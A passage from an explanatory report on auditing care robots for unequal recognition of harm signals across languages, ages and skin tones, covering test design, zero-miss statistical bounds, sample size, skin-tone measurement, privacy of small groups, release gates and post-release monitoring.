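*Disentangling Speaker and Language Effects in Cross-Lingual Speaker Verification for Iberian Languages* (Buitrago and Hernando, 2026) measures how much a comparison changes when the speakers stay the same. The software in the study checks whether two recordings come from the same person. The scores in the table measure how much its training depends on language. A score of 0 would mean that training data in either language works as well for the other language as that language's own data.

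| Language paired with Spanish | Bilingual speakers | Score with different speakers | Score with the same speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catalan | 300 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Basque | 64 | 1.41 | 1.55 |
| Portuguese | 40 | 2.15 | 1.47 |
| Galician | 21 | 0.51 | 0.31 |

For Portuguese, about a third of the apparent effect of language disappeared when the speakers were the same. For Basque, the effect grew slightly. Neither study tested emotion or pain, so the effect sizes may not carry over to either, but the method should.

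Bilingual speakers have limits as test subjects. *A Case Study on the Independence of Speech Emotion Recognition* (2021) reports that Bangla speakers tended to express emotions in English as they did in Bangla. Their English recordings would therefore understate the difference between the two communities. People who learned both languages early may be better subjects. *Human-like cross-language generalisation in deep neural speaker embeddings and its acoustic foundations* (2026) draws on existing recordings of such speakers in Cantonese and English, but uses only ten speakers, all women aged 19 to 32. Bilingual tests also leave out people who speak only one language, who may depend most on being understood in it. Auditors need bilingual speakers to find the cause of a gap, but they also need to test how well the robot protects monolingual speakers.

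### Running the whole robot

In a full-chain test, auditors could have the robot lift a weighted mannequin while a loudspeaker at the mannequin's head plays a complaint. They measure how long the arm takes to stop or ease its grip after the complaint starts. They also save the microphone recording, the transcript and the robot's decision so that engineers can find the stage that failed. A face on a flat screen is a poor substitute for a real one, so tests of facial expressions may need an actor beside the robot and someone holding a stop button.

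Auditors should run the trials in random order. Otherwise, a motor that gets noisier during the day could make the language tested last look worst. Ng and Kasneci's audit of whom robots help first had a similar weakness, because it always listed the favoured person as the first option. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) describes a robotics protocol that randomises the order and keeps evaluators from knowing which control program they are scoring. In a harm-recognition audit, the scorers could watch silent video of the arm so that they don't know which language the loudspeaker played.

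Auditors with thousands of results to grade may want to use a language model, but if it makes more mistakes in some languages, it can create or hide a gap between groups. In the institutes' exercise, the model's grades differed from those of human evaluators in 18.9% of Japanese cases and 15.0% of Telugu ones, and in more than 5% of cases in six of the ten languages. Checking whether a robot's arm stopped doesn't require a model, because sensors can establish that, but people who know the language still need to judge whether the robot's spoken reply was suitable.

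### How many trials are enough

A test without a single miss doesn't prove that a robot never misses. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of n independent trials without a miss is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the miss rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Carter and Woolson (2004) derive this formula in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* for small medical trials in which no patient has a particular side effect, and they warn against concluding that the treatment is harmless.

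| Trials without a miss | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | Just under 1% |
| 2,995 | Just under 0.1% |

The wheelchair-mounted arm that obeyed 20 of 20 stop commands belongs in the first row. *Physical AI* (2026) gives a minimum success rate of 83.2% for this result, or a miss rate of up to 16.8%. It uses a two-sided interval, which splits the 5% risk of error between a bound that is too high and one that is too low. Either a one-sided or a two-sided interval is acceptable if the auditor chooses it in advance.

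Twelve languages, three signals and three age groups make 108 combinations. Showing a miss rate under 1% in every combination takes 299 trials for each, or 32,292 in total. At five minutes per trial, one robot would need 336 eight-hour days.

Even that plan would reject nearly every good robot. A robot with a true miss rate of 0.1% has a 74% chance of completing a single cell without a miss, but almost no chance of completing all 108 without one. Auditors can allow for one miss in a cell by running more trials, and would then need 473 to show a miss rate under 1%.

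A less strict target requires far fewer trials. Showing that recall is above 90% takes 29 trials per cell without a miss, or 3,132 across all cells. But a robot whose true recall is 95% would pass this test only 23% of the time, so a manufacturer would do better to choose a longer test that permits some misses.

Comparing two groups takes more trials than many people expect. Auditors usually aim for 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a gap that really exists, and accept a 5% chance of finding one that doesn't. For recalls of 95% and 90%, the approximate number of harm signals per group is:

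n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.10) / (0.95 − 0.90)² ≈ 430

Detecting a one-point gap, between 95% and 94%, would take a sample of more than 8,000 per group. Comparing every group with every other also produces false discoveries. Twelve languages and three age groups form 36 groups and 630 pairs, so about 31 pairs would appear to differ by chance even if the robot treated everyone equally. It is better to test each group against a fixed minimum and choose a few comparisons beforehand.

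### Why repeated clips count for less

All these calculations assume independent trials. Ten clips of one woman are not independent, because whatever makes her voice hard to recognise affects all ten. Medical researchers adjust for this with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of clips per person, and ρ measures how alike one person's results are, from 0 (no more alike than those of different people) to 1 (identical). Dividing the total number of clips by the design effect gives the effective sample size. *Social support systems as determinants of self-management and quality of life* uses this formula to plan a study of 1,800 diabetes patients in clusters of 100. With a ρ of only 0.03, the design effect is 3.97, so the patients provide about as much information as 450 unrelated ones.

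Suppose an auditor records 30 people ten times each, and ρ is 0.3. The design effect is 3.7, so the 300 clips count as about 81 independent ones. If the robot misses none, the upper bound on the miss rate is about 3.6% instead of 1%. The auditor needs more people, because more clips from the same 30 can never raise the effective sample size above 30 / 0.3, or 100. If each person gave one clip of each signal, the full audit would need 299 people in each of the 36 groups of language and age, or 10,764 in all.

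A study with too few speakers can be unable to reach a conclusion, however much speech it records from each. *Phoneme-identity depth profiles do not reliably predict LoRA placement for dysarthric ASR* (2026) tested recognition of impaired speech, and one of its datasets had six speakers. With its exact test, the smallest possible p-value for that dataset was 0.031, which rose to 0.094 after correction for testing three hypotheses, so no result could have reached the usual threshold of 0.05.

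Auditors can reflect this uncertainty by resampling whole speakers, as *How Much Prosody Does Your ASR Encoder Already Know* (2026) does. A computer redraws the speakers at random, with repeats, 1,000 times and recalculates the result each time. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) resamples individual utterances instead. For one recogniser, it reports error rates of 16.1% for African accents (interval 8.7% to 23.9%) and 9.4% for accents from England (interval 7.5% to 11.6%). These intervals overlap, and resampling speakers would probably widen them.

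### Sharing evidence between groups

Pooling results from several groups reduces the number of trials needed but depends on the groups being similar. If 299 trials spread evenly over the 108 cells produced no misses, the average miss rate would be under 1%, but each cell would have fewer than three trials on average. A robot that misses 32% of signals in one cell and none elsewhere has an average miss rate of 0.3%, and three trials in the bad cell have a 31% chance of producing no misses.

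*Memory Without Curation* (2026) pools robot trials across tasks and notes that this treats the tasks as exchangeable, meaning that nobody has a reason beforehand to expect one to go worse than another. That assumption doesn't hold for languages and ages, because auditors have reason to expect worse results for some than for others.

Partial pooling is a compromise in which a statistical model estimates one effect for each language, age group and signal, then adds them up. This takes 16 estimates instead of one for each of the 108 combinations. The model can also estimate a separate effect for each speaker, as *Model-Based Approach for Measuring the Fairness in ASR* (2021) proposes for speech recognition errors. *Towards measuring fairness in speech recognition* (2024) applies this method to groups that differ in age, gender, ethnicity, region and language background. But adding up effects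 assumes that age has the same effect in every group. In the SynPain test, the age gap ran in opposite directions for East Asian and South Asian faces. Some models also pull the estimate for a small group towards the average, which can hide the failure an audit should find. Partial pooling can help auditors decide where to test next, but a combination with few trials should not pass because of results from other combinations.

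Auditors can save effort more safely with a sequential test, which checks results as they arrive and stops when they are clear enough. One such method described in *Physical AI* reduced trials by up to 32%. Auditors can also use component tests, which take less effort, to find groups on which the system performs poorly, then give those groups more full-chain trials. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) addresses how to combine a few real trials with many simulated ones and still draw valid conclusions. For harm recognition, the simulator would need realistic voices and faces from every group, which may be the hardest part to build.

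### Recording who belongs to which group

To compare groups, auditors must know who belongs to each. Participants can report their age, the language they speak at home, where they learned it and, if they wish, their ethnicity. But cameras respond to skin colour, and ethnicity is a poor stand-in for it.

Cabanas, Pedro and Mery (2025), in *TrustSkin*, compared two ways of measuring skin tone from photographs. The usual one is the individual typology angle (ITA):

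ITA = arctan((L − 50) / b) × 180/π

The first method classes skin by an angle calculated from L, which is lightness from 0 for black to 100 for white, and b, which is the position between blue and yellow. Skin counts as light above 55°, medium from 30° to 55°, and dark below 30°. A face with L = 58 and b = 16 has an angle of 27° and counts as dark. If a brighter lamp raises L to 62 and b stays the same, the angle becomes 37° and the same person counts as medium. The second method uses lightness and hue, which distinguishes reddish from yellowish skin, and has an extra rule for brown tones.

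Cabanas and colleagues sorted 2,864 test photographs into skin-tone groups, once by ITA and once by hue and lightness, and compared one emotion classifier's recall across the groups. The gap between the best and worst groups was 9.1 percentage points with ITA and 10.6 with hue and lightness. They argue that the gap may be smaller with ITA because it puts some people in the wrong group, which hides part of the difference. That is plausible, and it is a good reason not to choose a measure because it makes a product look fairest.

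The evidence for it is thin, however, because the second method placed only 52 photographs in the dark group and the researchers had no direct skin measurements to show which method was right. Both methods also gave the lowest recall of fear for medium skin, not dark skin. An auditor who records participants in person can do better by measuring their skin with an instrument under standard light and keeping the exact values instead of only three categories.

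Detailed records threaten privacy, even without names. A file describing an 84-year-old Portuguese speaker with dementia may identify her if she is the only such person in a care home, and a recording of her face or voice can identify her anywhere. Auditors can store group details separately from recordings, run the software where the recordings are kept instead of copying them, and delete what they no longer need. They may also have to leave results for very small groups out of published reports. They should still warn the manufacturer that there is too little evidence about such a group, because privacy rules could otherwise hide the people the robot serves worst.

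### Deciding on release

An audit should not let a good average make up for a dangerous failure. *Voice-first generative artificial intelligence in healthcare requires end-to-end patient-safety validation* (Hussein, 2026) applies this principle to health assistants that talk with patients. Under its proposal, developers would first define the intended use, and clinicians would decide which failures are critical. The system would then have to pass separate checks on whether it recognises important speech, preserves its meaning, fits local medical practice, detects risk and can reach a human, and gives advice that the patient can understand and act on. A sixth area covers governance. The safety gates are "non-compensatory", which means that a high score on one can't offset failing another.

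Hussein illustrates this with a hypothetical system that checks on Somali-speaking patients after surgery. Missing a warning sign could prevent the system's release even if its average performance was good. The proposal sets no universal numerical thresholds, and Hussein calls it "an untested conceptual proposal, not a validated standard". It concerns voice assistants, though its central rule suits robots that touch people even better.

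If auditors apply the rule too literally, manufacturers will benefit from testing less. A robot with a miss rate of 0.1% has a 26% chance of at least one miss in 299 trials and a 95% chance in 2,995. The auditor should therefore fix the number of trials in advance and distinguish an isolated miss from a repeatable one. If the robot repeatedly misses the same Portuguese complaint from different speakers, it should fail for Portuguese, however well it does on other phrases.

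The decision should depend on the statistical bound as well as the measured rate. Suppose the minimum recall is 90% and the robot misses 24 of 300 independent harm signals in Portuguese. Its measured recall is 92%, but its true recall could be as low as 89%, so the audit has not shown that it meets the minimum. The manufacturer can run more trials, improve the robot, or release it only for groups that have passed, with a human carer for everyone else. The robot must also stay under the maximum false alarm rate for each group.

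### Monitoring after release

Complaints can't show how often a released robot fails, and drug regulators have the same problem with side effects. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that regulators' guidance advises against calculating how often a side effect occurs from voluntary reports. If a trial of n people found no cases, the guidance favours the "rule of three", which puts the upper bound on the side effect's frequency at 3/n. This rule is a quick approximation of the formula for a test without a miss, and it also applies to age and gender groups.

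To estimate the miss rate in use, reviewers have to check moments that the system treated as harmless. In the earlier example of 1,000 callers, the phone assistant recorded 190 callers with the local accent and 728 others as not in pain. If reviewers listened to 100 random calls from each group, they would expect to find about five missed complaints among the local callers and one among the others. A random sample of 100 calls from the whole log would contain about two missed complaints, too few to show which group had the higher miss rate.

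Reviewing recordings of people being washed or lifted is far more intrusive than listening to phone calls. After a sample of transfers, a care home could instead ask residents in their own language whether anything hurt or frightened them, and compare their answers with the robot's log. It should also count the residents who refuse to use the robot again.

The manufacturer should repeat the full-chain tests after every software update, since newer speech recognisers have sometimes been much worse for particular accents. Before release, the manufacturer and buyers should agree on which test results would lead them to suspend the robot's use for a group, and who would care for those people in the meantime.
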